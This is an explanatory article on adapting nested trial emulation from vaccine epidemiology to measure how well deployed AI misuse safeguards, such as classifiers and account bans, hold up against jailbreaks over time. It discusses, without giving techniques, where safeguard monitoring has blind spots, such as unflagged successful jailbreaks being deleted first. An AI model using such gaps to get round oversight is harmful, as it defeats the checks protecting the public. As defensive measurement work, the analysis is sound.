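# Estimating how well deployed AI safeguards hold up over time from usage logs: nested trial emulation and the problem of pooled estimates

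## Safeguards, usage logs and the question of effectiveness

An AI safeguard is a measure that stops a deployed model from giving harmful help, for instance with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Some users try to get that help anyway with a jailbreak, which is a prompt or conversation meant to get past the safeguards. Companies that run AI models keep logs of their traffic, including these attempts. Nested trial emulation, a statistical method from epidemiology, may be able to use such logs to estimate how much a safeguard prevents and how that changes as attackers change their methods. It treats the records as if they came from a series of randomised trials, with a new trial starting every week or month. Epidemiologists have used it to track how effective COVID-19 vaccines were while the virus was changing. A search repeated in December 2026 found no published study that applies it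 to AI safeguards, so anyone who argues that it would work there has to reason from results in medicine and separate research on jailbreaks.

### Kinds of safeguard

Providers seldom rely on one safeguard. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe the set they expect a leading AI company to use. In their hypothetical case, the company trains the model to refuse certain requests. It also uses classifiers, separate AI systems that sort text into harmful and harmless. One classifier checks each prompt, and another checks the reply together with the prompt. The company suspends, warns and finally bans accounts that keep sending suspicious requests, and identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name. It also pays for reports of new jailbreaks and uses them to update the model and the classifiers every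 24 hours.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists training, real-time classifiers, warnings and account termination, as well as a milder measure, adding instructions to the model's prompt when a classifier detects possible misuse. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, flagged requests go to an older, less capable model instead of being refused. Anthropic said these safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024, with 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals.

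Because the layers overlap, researchers have to pick one to study. An account is "screened" if its traffic passes through that layer and "unscreened" otherwise. An unscreened account may still be using a model with refusal training, in which case the comparison measures only what the extra layer adds to that training.

### What the logs record

A typical log entry records the account, time, model version, prompt, response, classifier score and any enforcement action that followed. OpenAI says its abuse monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Microsoft's classifiers assign severity levels to harmful content in both prompts and responses. No standard field records whether a jailbreak succeeded, so a person or another AI model has to assess the response.

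The records also have gaps that affect any study longer than a month. OpenAI keeps its abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default and lets approved customers exclude their content from them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days of retention for the company's strongest models, even for organisations that otherwise have none, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years and their classification scores for up to seven. But a jailbreak that gets past every classifier is never flagged, so some of the records that would show the safeguard failing are among the first to be deleted. To follow a safeguard over half a year, a provider would need to grade conversations, or a random sample of them, before deletion and store the results.

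An account is also not the same as a person. Anthropic lets business customers choose whether to pass on hashed (scrambled) identifiers for their own users, and without these a single account can represent all of a company's customers. Outside researchers have less information for identifying users. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The first has no user identifiers, and in the second Kireyev had to tell users apart by hashed internet address.

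### Success rates and effectiveness

The share of jailbreak attempts in a log that succeed is a poor guide to what a safeguard does, because it also depends on the attackers' skill and on the model. The model matters because an attack can get past the safeguard and still produce little of use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Anthropic's classifiers, reports tests of two attacks that disguise requests and answers. The attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a science test from 74% to 32% and 49%. A stronger model might have lost less accuracy, and the success rate would then have been higher with the same safeguard.

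Success rates from deliberate testing have a similar problem. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparisons of unlike things or on measurements of low validity. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026) adds that earlier evaluations tested models without the filters normally used in deployment. Cunningham and colleagues report that their newest classifier system flags 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor, but this rate mainly measures the burden on ordinary users and can't substitute for a success rate.

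None of these numbers is compared with what would have happened to the same accounts in the same weeks without the safeguard. Without that comparison, a rising success rate can be mistaken for a failing safeguard. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2% of screened accounts achieve a successful jailbreak in March and 6% do in April, but that without the safeguard the rate would have risen from 4% to 24% because a new style of attack had spread. The safeguard prevented half of the successes in March and three quarters in April, so it became more effective even though the success rate tripled.

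Vaccine researchers measure protection in the same way, as one minus a risk ratio:

effectiveness = 1 − (risk of a successful jailbreak when screened ÷ risk when unscreened)

A value of 100% means that the safeguard stops all misuse that would otherwise have succeeded, zero means that it makes no difference, and a negative value means that misuse succeeds more often in screened accounts than in unscreened ones. The measure does not count harmless requests that the safeguard refuses, so a filter that blocked all traffic would score 100%.

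*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a filter that checks prompts before they reach the model. The model answered 527 of 720 harmful prompts without the filter and 17 of 720 with it, so the filter's effectiveness was 1 − 17/527, or 96.8%. The prompts came from two lists, and the filter worked better on one than on the other. The number answered fell from 349 to 2 on the first list (99.4%) and from 178 to 15 on the second (91.6%). The overall figure of 96.8% therefore depends on how many prompts each list contributed. The same problem can occur in logs that cover several months, when one style of jailbreak replaces another.

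### The target trial and confounding

That test could run the same prompts through the system twice, with and without the safeguard. A live user's prompt goes to a system that either has the safeguard or does not, so the other outcome is never observed. A randomised trial would solve this by assigning accounts to screening at random and counting the successful jailbreaks in each group. But the provider would then be deliberately withholding protection where it might be needed. Kireyev raises the same objection to experiments on refusals, which require a company to comply deliberately with risky prompts.

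Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, proposed a method for when a trial is not feasible. Researchers write down the protocol of the trial they would have liked to run, the target trial, and imitate it with existing records. The protocol specifies the eligibility criteria, the treatments compared, how they are assigned, the length of follow-up, the outcome, the effect to be estimated and the analysis plan. Their example is the effect of hormone therapy on the five-year risk of breast cancer, estimated from a database of health care claims. If the imitation succeeds, it gives the same estimate as the real trial would have, apart from random variation. For AI safeguards, the target trial might test whether a new output classifier lowers an account's risk of at least one successful jailbreak within twelve weeks.

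Safeguards in usage logs are not assigned at random. Providers have reasons for screening some accounts and not others, and those reasons tend to be related to how likely an account is to attempt a jailbreak. This is confounding, which is a difference between the groups, other than the safeguard, that also affects the outcome. For example, Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the same split for the next versions in September. These vetted partners are presumably much less inclined to misuse the model than the general public. If few of them tried anything harmful, comparing the two versions would make the public version's safeguards look useless even if they worked.

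Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a classifier prevents 75% of successful jailbreaks in every kind of account. It lowers the risk from 20% to 5% in suspicious accounts and from 0.4% to 0.1% in ordinary ones. The provider screens 900 of its 1,000 suspicious accounts but only 1,000 of its 10,000 ordinary ones. The screened group then has 46 successful jailbreaks in 1,900 accounts (2.4%), and the unscreened group has 56 in 9,100 (0.6%). Comparing these two groups directly makes the classifier appear to nearly quadruple the risk. Comparing screened and unscreened accounts within each kind of account recovers the 75% reduction.

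That repair works only if the logs contain whatever made the provider suspicious. Hernán and Robins warn that without enough information on the confounders, nobody can imitate random assignment, and that the danger may be especially serious when a treatment is compared with no treatment. One warning sign they suggest is a difference in an outcome that the treatment should not affect. A classifier built to catch requests about biological weapons should have no effect on attempts at financial fraud, so if screened and unscreened accounts differ in fraud attempts, the groups probably differed from the start. *The Target Trial Framework for Causal Inference From Observational Data* (Hernán, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2025) states more generally that the framework fixes problems of incorrect design but not limitations of the data.

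### Two clocks

"Does the safeguard still work?" can mean two things. Protection may change with the date, because different jailbreaks are in circulation in June than in January. It may also change with the time that an account has faced the safeguard, because its user has had longer to look for a way around. DeMonte, Shook-Sa and Hudgens (2026), in *Assessing Vaccine Effectiveness in Observational Studies via Nested Trial Emulation*, separate the same two questions for COVID-19 vaccines and write effectiveness with an index for each:

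VE<sub>j</sub>(k) = 1 − (risk by week k if vaccinated ÷ risk by week k if unvaccinated), among people eligible for trial j

Here j is the week in which an emulated trial starts, and k is the number of weeks since that start. Variation across j suggests an effect of calendar time, and variation across k suggests an effect of time since vaccination. The two are easily confused because each week of follow-up is also a calendar week, but trials with different starting dates help to separate them. In week 20, accounts first screened in week 1 face the same circulating jailbreaks as accounts first screened in week 15, but they have had 14 more weeks to practise.

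DeMonte and colleagues note that fading protection after vaccination may be a reason to give booster doses, while a decline that coincides with new variants may be a reason to change the formulation. Similarly, if a safeguard's decline is tied to an account's own exposure, the provider would have reason to act sooner against accounts that keep probing, whereas a decline tied to the date would be a reason to retrain the classifier on recent attacks.

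Research on jailbreaks suggests that the effectiveness of safeguards changes both over calendar time and with the time a user spends trying to evade them. Piet and colleagues (2025) found in *JailbreaksOverTime* that detectors trained at one point in time did poorly against newer attacks. Clymer and colleagues propose having testers plot the number of harmful requests they get answered against the hours they spend evading safeguards. In tests reported by Cunningham and colleagues, testers found four jailbreaks that worked on all the target questions against an older classifier system, after a self-reported average of 27 hours, and one against its successor, after 100 hours. These testers were recruited and worked to instructions, and ordinary users may learn more slowly or give up.

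### How far the vaccine comparison goes

Virus variants are a fair model for attack waves, which are periods when one jailbreak style or mix of styles dominates. In both cases, a defence built against earlier threats faces newer ones, and an average over the whole period can hide changes in how well the defence works.

The comparison with vaccines is weaker for changes that depend on time since protection began. Antibody levels fall in the months after vaccination even if the virus stays the same, whereas a classifier with frozen parameters gives the same text the same score on day 200 as on day 1. If protection for an account declines while the classifier and the attacks in circulation stay fixed, the cause must be a change in the users, most obviously in what they have learned.

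Attackers also learn from each other, which makes the effect of a user's own experience harder to separate from the effect of calendar time. Someone spends weeks finding a way past a safeguard and posts it, and the next day it works for accounts that never probed anything. Vaccine studies usually assume that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. DeMonte and colleagues defend this assumption for their data by pointing out that they studied only people aged 80 and over, who were less than a tenth of the region's population. A similar defence seems hard to make for AI safeguards, because people trade jailbreaks online.

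The safeguard itself also changes, sometimes within weeks. After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier and brought the model back on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Unlike a vaccine dose, which cannot be improved after injection, a classifier can be updated for every screened account at once. Effectiveness may therefore rise or fall over time, and an analyst needs the update dates to interpret either change.

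The closest published work does not answer these questions. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) applies epidemiological reasoning to records of experts working with AI, but it is a concept paper about standardised measurement and does not estimate any safeguard's effect. Kireyev estimates a causal effect from chat logs, using the fact that a model given nearly identical prompts sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. The outcome is whether users send another message, not whether the refusal prevented a jailbreak. For about half of the models that allowed a precise estimate, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In one deployment the estimate was positive, though not distinguishable from zero, which Kireyev traced to persistent users who retried the refused request. Such retries matter for evaluating safeguards because a log analysis that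 counted each refusal as a harm prevented would miss any retry that later succeeded.

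## Setting up nested trials on safeguard logs

An analysis can allow for such retries by following accounts over time instead of counting refusals. As a running example with invented numbers, suppose a provider has built a new classifier that checks prompts and replies. Over 26 weeks, it rolls the classifier out account by account, always at midnight on a Monday, and accounts with suspicious traffic get it sooner than the rest. Refusal training and the rules for bans stay the same for everyone. The provider wants to know how much the classifier lowers an account's risk of a successful jailbreak, and whether that effect changes over the 26 weeks.

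### The protocol

DeMonte and colleagues set out their vaccine study in a table, with the target trial in one column and its imitation from health records in the next. The same layout works for the classifier:

| Component | Target trial | Imitation from the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Accounts that were active in the past four weeks, do not yet have the new classifier and have no confirmed successful jailbreak so far | Same, judged only from records made before the trial starts |
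| Strategies | Switch the classifier on now and keep it on, or leave it off throughout follow-up | Same |
| Time zero | Midnight on the Monday when the trial starts | Same |
| Assignment | Random, at time zero | The provider's rollout decides. Accounts that get the classifier that Monday form the screened arm, and all other eligible accounts form the unscreened arm |
| Follow-up | Until the first confirmed success, the user closes the account, the account departs from its strategy, or 12 weeks have passed. Banned accounts stay in the count | Same |
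| Outcome | First reply that a grader, unaware of the arm, confirms as harmful help of the kind the classifier should stop | Same, with grading done before the logs expire |
| Contrast | One minus the ratio of the risk if all eligible accounts were screened to the risk if none were | Same |
| Analysis | Compare the arms, with weights for accounts that depart from their strategy | Same, with further adjustment for differences between the arms at time zero |

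Eligibility, assignment and the start of follow-up all happen at the same moment. If the analyst instead put accounts in the screened arm because they got the classifier later, the weeks before they got it would be immortal time, which is follow-up when the outcome could not have occurred given how the groups were defined. The rule is easy to keep when accounts switch only on Mondays. A provider that turned on the classifier for accounts at any hour could start a trial every day. Vaccine records need a looser rule, and DeMonte and colleagues place people in the vaccinated arm if they get a first dose within seven days of enrolment.

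Whether an account counts as active depends only on its use in the weeks before time zero. Screening may drive some users away, so also requiring accounts to stay active afterwards would remove different kinds of accounts from the two arms.

If the classifier's flags lead to bans, some of its protection comes from those bans, and dropping accounts when they are banned would leave that part out. In this protocol, a banned account therefore stays in its arm until week 12, with no further successes. This overstates the protection if the user returns under another name.

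The provider may also update the classifier during the study. The vaccine study had a similar complication because people could receive either of two vaccines, and of those who completed the course, 90% had Pfizer-BioNTech and 10% had Moderna. DeMonte and colleagues interpret their estimate as the effect of a policy that allowed both, and warn that it may not hold where the mix is very different. An estimate for a classifier that changed four times in half a year would likewise describe the effect of the provider's screening policy over that period, not the effect of any single version.

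The protocol estimates the classifier's effect when accounts keep to their strategy, which trialists call a per-protocol effect. *TrialEmulation* (Su, Rezvani and colleagues, 2024), a paper on software for this kind of analysis, also describes the intention-to-treat effect, which compares the arms as they were at the start and ignores later switches. The intention-to-treat effect would be a poor choice during a rollout. An account that started in the unscreened arm and got the classifier after two weeks would be screened for ten of its twelve weeks and still count as unscreened. The arms would grow more alike every week, and the classifier would seem to lose its effect even if it still worked as well.

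### Choosing the unit

Although the classifier acts on single messages, comparing messages can overstate its effectiveness, because screening also affects how many messages people send. If an unscreened user gets harmful help on the first attempt and a screened user gets it on the tenth, the success rate per message is 100% without the classifier and 10% with it. The classifier then appears 90% effective, even though both users got what they wanted. Comparing conversations has the same problem whenever a refused user opens a new one, and it also splits up attacks that span several conversations.

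Following accounts keeps retries together, and in this example the provider also turns the classifier on or off by account. But one person can hold several accounts. Someone whose screened account keeps getting refusals may move to an unscreened one and succeed there. The log then has a failure in the screened arm and a success in the unscreened arm, both from the same person, so the classifier appears to have prevented a jailbreak that it only moved to another account. A provider could reduce this error by linking accounts that share payment details, if it holds them.

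Business customers are harder to handle because thousands of people may use the model through a single account. Suppose that each end user has a 0.1% risk of a successful jailbreak without the classifier and a 0.025% risk with it, an effectiveness of 75%. For a customer with 10,000 independent end users, the risk of at least one success is over 99.9% without the classifier and about 92% with it. Effectiveness measured per customer is only 8%, even though the classifier protects each end user just as well. "At least one success" is therefore a nearly useless outcome for a unit this large.

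If a business customer passes on hashed identifiers, the provider can count successes per end user. But the provider would still switch the classifier on for whole customers, and users of the same customer resemble each other. Forty customers with 10,000 users each can therefore provide far less information than 400,000 separate accounts, and the confidence intervals have to account for this clustering. The simplest solution is to analyse individual accounts and business customers separately.

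### From weekly records to a series of trials

The starting point is a table with one row per account per week. Su and colleagues list the columns their software needs: an identifier, the period, whether the treatment was on, whether the outcome occurred, whether the individual was eligible, and any characteristics that could confound the comparison. From such a table, the analyst builds the trials as follows:

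1. On the Monday of week *j*, find every account that meets the eligibility criteria.
2. Copy each of these accounts into trial *j*. The copy goes into the screened arm if the account gets the classifier that Monday, and into the unscreened arm if it does not.
3. Follow each copy week by week. If an account with a copy in the unscreened arm gets the classifier later on, stop following that copy at that point.
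4. Move on to the next Monday, check eligibility again and repeat.

Stopping a copy in step 3 is called artificial censoring. The account is still in the logs, but its later weeks are not evidence of what happens without the classifier. An account can appear in the unscreened arm of many trials but in the screened arm of only one, because it stops being eligible once it has the classifier.

Here is what happens to an account that gets the classifier at the start of week 3 and achieves a successful jailbreak in week 5:

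| Trial | Calendar week | Week of follow-up | Arm | Success | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Unscreened | No | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Unscreened | No | 1.11 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Unscreened | No | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | Screened | No | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | Screened | No | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | Screened | Yes | 1 |

The account contributes two unscreened weeks to trial 1 before the analyst censors that copy, and one to trial 2. It enters trial 3 on the day it gets the classifier, and the success counts only in that trial, in the third week of follow-up. The five weeks of records become six rows because week 2 appears in both trial 1 and trial 2. The last column holds the weights that correct for censoring.

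Some successes count more than once. If an account never got the classifier and succeeded in week 2, its success would appear in both trial 1 and trial 2. This does not bias the estimates, because in both trials the account was eligible, unscreened and still being followed at the time. But the copies are not independent, and treating them as if they were would make the results look more precise than they are. DeMonte and colleagues use a variance formula that groups each person's copies together. The common alternative is the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many random resamples of the people. They note that the bootstrap is slow on large datasets, and that some researchers have discarded data to make it feasible.

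The provider in the example can start 14 trials with a full 12 weeks of follow-up. The last one runs from week 14 to week 25, after which every account has the classifier. The provider could also start trials after week 14, with shorter follow-up. Keogh, Gran and colleagues (2021) describe both options in *Causal inference in survival analysis using longitudinal observational data* and use the second.

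These trials start on calendar dates, so all accounts in a trial start in the same week and face the same attacks. *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* (Gervasoni, De Bus and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such calendar-time trials with visit-time trials, where the clock starts at an event in each individual's history. In intensive care, the first visit-time trial might start on each patient's day of admission and the second a day later. For accounts, the clock would start on the day of sign-up. Accounts that joined in January and in June would then fall into the same trial even though they faced different jailbreaks, which would blur any change between attack waves.

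Using calendar dates also lets new accounts join later trials. DeMonte and colleagues studied a fixed group of people who were all eligible on 15 February 2021, so each later trial contained a subset of the people in the one before. A provider gains accounts every week, and some of them may belong to people it has already banned. Leaving out everyone who signed up after week 1 could exclude many of the most determined attackers. However, a new account has almost no history for the analyst to adjust for.

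### Effectiveness in each trial and the weights

Effectiveness in trial *j* by week *k* follows the formula that DeMonte and colleagues use for vaccines, with screened and unscreened accounts in place of vaccinated and unvaccinated people. To estimate each of the two risks, the analyst first works out a weekly hazard, *h*, for each arm. This is the share of copies without a success so far that have their first one in that week. The hazards then combine into a cumulative risk:

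risk by week k = 1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(k))

Suppose the hazard in the first three weeks is 2%, 2% and 3% in the unscreened arm, and 0.5%, 0.5% and 1% in the arm screened by the classifier. The risk by week 3 is then 6.8% and 2.0%, respectively, so effectiveness is 71%. In week 3 alone, the classifier prevents only 67% of successes, down from 75% in the first two weeks. Because the measure is cumulative, it falls slowly when a safeguard starts to fail late in follow-up.

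Ignoring why copies leave the unscreened arm would bias the hazards. The provider applies the classifier to suspicious accounts first, so the copies that remain unscreened are increasingly the harmless ones, and their low risk makes the classifier look less useful than it is. Adjusting for an account's history at time zero is not enough, because a user who starts testing the model's limits in week 4 may attract the provider's attention and be screened in week 5.

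The usual correction is to give more weight to the copies that remain, according to how unlikely they were to remain:

W<sub>j</sub>(k) = 1 ÷ [p<sub>j</sub>(2) × p<sub>j</sub>(3) × … × p<sub>j</sub>(k)], with W<sub>j</sub>(1) = 1

Here p<sub>j</sub>(m) is the probability that an account still has its original status at the start of follow-up week *m*, given its history and that it has kept that status so far. An account that had a one-in-three chance of staying unscreened this long counts three times, once for itself and twice for similar accounts that the analyst censored.

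Suppose every Monday the provider switches the classifier on for 40% of the remaining suspicious accounts and 10% of the remaining ordinary ones. A copy is still unscreened in the third week of follow-up only if its account was not selected on either of two Mondays. For a suspicious account, the probability of this is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which gives a weight of 1 ÷ 0.36 = 2.78. For an ordinary account, it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives a weight of 1.23. The account in the table above is ordinary, so its unscreened copy has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11 after one Monday. Its screened copy keeps a weight of 1 because this provider never switches the classifier off.

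Leaving out the weights can change the estimate substantially. For example, a trial's unscreened arm might start with copies of 1,000 suspicious and 1,000 ordinary accounts. By the third week, 360 suspicious and 810 ordinary copies remain, ignoring the few that have already succeeded. If the risk that week is 5% for suspicious accounts and 0.5% for ordinary ones, the remaining copies have an average risk of 1.9%. Weighting makes each group count as 1,000 again, which raises the average to 2.75%, the same as if none had left. If the classifier prevents 75% of successes in both groups and the screened arm has the same even mix, the estimated effectiveness for that week is 64% without weights and 75% with them.

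These weights don't adjust for the difference between the arms at time zero. Keogh and colleagues adjust for it by including each individual's characteristics at the start of the trial in the outcome regression. DeMonte and colleagues instead include the probability of assignment in the product. The screened copy in trial 3 would then have a weight of 10, because an ordinary account had only a 10% chance of getting the classifier that Monday. They also multiply in the probability of not being lost to follow-up, which here would account for users who close their accounts.

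Medical researchers have to estimate these probabilities, typically with a logistic regression that predicts who starts treatment and when. If the regression leaves out something that affects both treatment and outcome, the weights are wrong. An AI provider may be in a better position because it chose the order of the rollout and could have recorded the rule it used. If it had turned the safeguard on for accounts in random batches, it would know every probability exactly.

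Estimated weights can be checked in at least two ways. Su and colleagues recommend stabilised weights, which have a second probability in the numerator, predicted only from what was known at time zero. These vary less and should average about one, so an average far from one suggests that the model is wrong. DeMonte and colleagues compared the characteristics of vaccinated and unvaccinated people before and after weighting, and found that weighting left the two groups adequately balanced in every trial, except for age in some. A provider could make the same comparison for account age, traffic volume and past flags.

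### History and software

DeMonte and colleagues credit nested trial emulation to Hernán, Robins and García Rodríguez, who proposed it in 2005 in a comment on the Women's Health Initiative, a randomised trial of hormone therapy. That trial had found more coronary heart disease among women assigned to oestrogen and progestin than among those given a placebo, but earlier observational studies had suggested that hormone users had less. According to *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* (2024), one commonly cited reason for the conflict is that the observational studies compared periods of hormone use with periods of non-use, a comparison that did not properly correspond to any target trial.

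*Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) reanalysed one of those observational sources, the Nurses' Health Study, by imitating the design and intention-to-treat analysis of the randomised trial. *Observational data for comparative effectiveness research* (Danaei, García Rodríguez and colleagues, 2013) applied the approach to electronic health records to estimate whether statins prevent coronary heart disease. Like usage logs, health records aren't collected for research, and the people in them start treatment at different times. The method has since become common in medicine. For example, *Cardiovascular outcomes and safety associated with statin therapy for primary prevention* (2026) uses Hong Kong hospital records to assess the eligibility of older people with diabetes in every calendar month from 2009 to 2015.

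These early papers described how to do the analysis but were less clear about what it estimates. Most reported hazard ratios, which are hard to interpret causally. Keogh and colleagues (2023) addressed this gap by showing that a sequence of trials can estimate the same difference in risk as an older method, the marginal structural model. That method follows each person once, from the time they first become eligible, and weights their whole treatment history. In their simulations, the sequence of trials was more precise at most follow-up times, partly because its weights were less extreme. In some scenarios it was less precise late in follow-up, partly because censoring discards everything that happens after a switch. Those late weeks would often be of interest in a safeguard study.

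Keogh and colleagues applied the method to dornase alfa, a cystic fibrosis drug that two thirds of UK patients were using in 2019. Randomised trials had been too short to settle whether the drug affects survival, and their combined risk ratio for death was 1.70, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 4.14. The team used a national patient registry with annual visits to follow people for up to 11 years. AI providers could be in a similar position if they test a classifier for a few weeks before release and then keep records of its use for much longer.

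Researchers do not have to program the method themselves. Su and colleagues' TrialEmulation is an R package that largely follows Danaei and colleagues' approach and succeeds the earlier program "initiators". It copies individuals into trials, calculates the weights, fits the outcome model and estimates the difference in risk. Researchers can calculate the risk ratio needed for effectiveness from the same two risks. Nothing in the required input is specific to medicine.

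The expanded dataset could be too large to process easily. In the running example, an account that stays unscreened until week 26 appears in all 14 trials for 12 weeks each, so it takes up 168 rows. A million such accounts would take up 168 million rows. TrialEmulation can process the data in chunks, and it can use case-control sampling, which keeps every row where the outcome occurred and only a sample of the others. Case-control sampling seems well suited to usage logs, where successful jailbreaks are presumably rare.

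### Where unscreened accounts could come from

Nested trials need accounts without the safeguard for comparison. The formal requirement, called positivity, is that every kind of eligible account must have some chance of being screened and some chance of being unscreened when a trial starts, and some chance of keeping that status afterwards. DeMonte and colleagues considered this plausible for their study because everyone over 80 could get a vaccine from the beginning of the rollout and nobody was certain to take it. An AI provider can switch on a classifier without its users' consent, so an unscreened group would exist only if something about the rollout created one.

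A staggered rollout, as in the running example, is probably the most useful source. Providers have engineering reasons to introduce a new system gradually, such as catching faults before they affect everyone. If the order of the rollout is unrelated to risk, the two arms are similar from the start. If the riskiest accounts come first, the analyst needs the weights, which can become very large. For example, if screening had a 40% chance of being switched on for each suspicious account every Monday, only about 4 in 1,000 of these accounts would still be unscreened in the twelfth week of follow-up, and each would have a weight of 276. A single success among them could change the result. Su and colleagues' software can cap the largest weights, for instance at the 99th percentile, but capping brings back some of the bias that the weights are meant to remove.

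New accounts may be a particular problem. A provider could easily apply the classifier to all new accounts from the first day while it works through the existing ones. There would then be no unscreened new accounts for comparison, so the study couldn't estimate the classifier's effect on new accounts.

A provider could also let business customers choose whether to use the classifier, and some would decline because of cost or delays. The unscreened group could then last for years and through several attack waves. But customers who choose extra screening are likely to be more careful in other ways, with filters of their own or stricter checks on who can use their product. Others might opt in because they have already had trouble with misuse, which would bias the comparison in the other direction. The logs may not record any of this. The approach would also fail for individual users, since someone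 planning a jailbreak has no reason to volunteer for screening.

Older models might supply a third group if a provider adds the classifier to its newest model and keeps serving earlier ones without it. The screened and unscreened arms would then differ in model as well as classifier. A jailbreak of an older model may yield less useful help because the model is less capable, which would make the unscreened risk too low and the classifier look less effective than it is. Users can also choose their model, so if attackers learn that the older one is easier to misuse, they will switch to it, and the unscreened arm will fill up with the people most likely to succeed. The comparison would be cleaner if the provider had served the same model both with and without the classifier for a while.

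### When everyone is screened

A rollout provides an unscreened comparison group only until every account is screened. Suppose the provider finishes in 10 weeks instead of 26, adding a tenth of its accounts each Monday. The unscreened arm then lasts nine weeks in trial 1, five weeks in trial 5 and one week in trial 9. Trial 10 has no unscreened arm. Effectiveness after nine weeks of screening can be estimated only in trial 1, so that estimate can't be compared with one from a later trial. If a new style of jailbreak appears in week 12, the trials can't be used to estimate how well the classifier works against it.

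The vaccine study came closer to this problem than its size suggests. It covered 110,623 people in the Italian region of Abruzzo, of whom 71% had received a first dose of one of the two vaccines by 9 May 2021. DeMonte and colleagues counted 310 cases of severe or fatal COVID-19 during unvaccinated time, and about 90% of them occurred before June. The Delta variant became dominant only in late June, so the comparison for it depended on about 30 unvaccinated cases at most. The study had those cases because part of the population remained unvaccinated, whereas a provider that completes its rollout has no usage without the safeguard left to compare.

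In the extreme case, a provider switches the classifier on for everyone on the same day, and positivity fails for every account from then on. A provider would naturally do this after discovering a serious jailbreak. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July 2026 with a new classifier, presumably no ordinary accounts were using the model without it.

The analyst could still compare the weeks before the switch with the weeks after it. Suppose that 4% of accounts jailbroke the model in the month before the switch, 1% did in the month after, and 3% did in the sixth month. If the risk without the classifier would have stayed at 4%, effectiveness has dropped from 75% to 25%. If new jailbreaks would have raised that risk to 12%, effectiveness is still 75%. The logs are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them would not show which is true. A regression fitted to the weeks before the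 switch could estimate the sixth month's risk without the classifier, but only by assuming that the earlier trend had continued.

A single switch date also means that all existing accounts reach their tenth week of screening in the same calendar week, so the provider cannot separate the effect of practice from the effect of new attacks. Accounts that sign up later start screening later, but they may belong to different kinds of people. To learn whether the safeguard has decayed, the provider would need evidence about unscreened risk from another source, such as a small, randomly chosen group of accounts left unscreened or tests that run recorded attacks with the classifier off.

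## Selection bias and immortal time in the logs

Even when a rollout leaves enough unscreened accounts for comparison, an analyst who compares the wrong accounts or starts counting at the wrong time can get a badly wrong estimate. Hernán, Sauer and colleagues (2016), in *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries*, trace many such errors to eligibility, assignment and the start of follow-up falling at different times. Aligning the three removes immortal time and some kinds of selection bias, but not the kinds that depend on which accounts remain and what the provider records about them.

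### Immortal time

Suppose a provider has 2,000 accounts, each with a 5% chance per week of a first successful jailbreak. The provider randomly picks half of them to get a new classifier after week 4. It also bans every account that succeeds, so any that succeed in the first four weeks never get the classifier. Suppose also that the classifier has no effect. At the end of week 8, an analyst compares the accounts that ever had the classifier with those that never did.

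Of the 1,000 accounts due for screening, 1,000 × 0.95<sup>4</sup> = 815 reach week 5 without a success and get the classifier. The other 185 have already succeeded, so they join the never-screened group, along with the 1,000 accounts that were not due for screening. Over the eight weeks, the analyst finds:

- Ever screened: 815 × (1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>) = 151 successes among 815 accounts, a risk of 18.5%
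- Never screened: 185 + 1,000 × (1 − 0.95<sup>8</sup>) = 522 successes among 1,185 accounts, a risk of 44%
- Apparent effectiveness: 1 − 18.5 ÷ 44 = 58%

The useless classifier seems to prevent more than half of all successes. An ever-screened account could not have succeeded in weeks 1 to 4 (the immortal time), because the analyst would then have counted it in the other group.

Deleting the weeks before screening from the screened accounts' follow-up only partly helps. From week 5 on, the screened accounts have 5 successes per 100 weeks of follow-up. The never-screened group still includes the 185 accounts that succeeded before their screening date, which raises its rate to 7.3, so the classifier still looks 31% effective. *A structural description of biases that generate immortal time* (2025) argues that the name "immortal time bias" is misleading because the real source is selection or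 misclassification. In this example, the analyst has misclassified the 185 accounts by counting them as never screened.

Nested trials remove the error because no account's arm depends on anything that happens after the trial starts. The first trial with a screened arm starts on the Monday of week 5. By then, 815 accounts in each half are eligible because they have had no success. Both arms have a risk of 18.5% over the next four weeks, so the estimated effectiveness is zero, which is correct.

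*Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* objects that routine medical care often has no single moment when treated and untreated patients are equally under consideration for a drug. For example, doctors may delay statins for an older patient who is frail or takes other medicines. A weekly rollout has less of this problem, because the provider decides about all the remaining accounts every Monday.

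Immortal time can return if the analyst defines an arm by how long screening lasted. Someone studying decay might compare accounts screened for at least eight weeks with accounts that never had the classifier. But if a ban ends an account's screening, only accounts that go eight weeks without a ban can enter the first group. Hernán and colleagues give the example of defining aspirin users as people who filled at least three prescriptions. If that takes a year, everyone in the aspirin group must have survived the year, and aspirin would seem to reduce deaths even if it had no effect.

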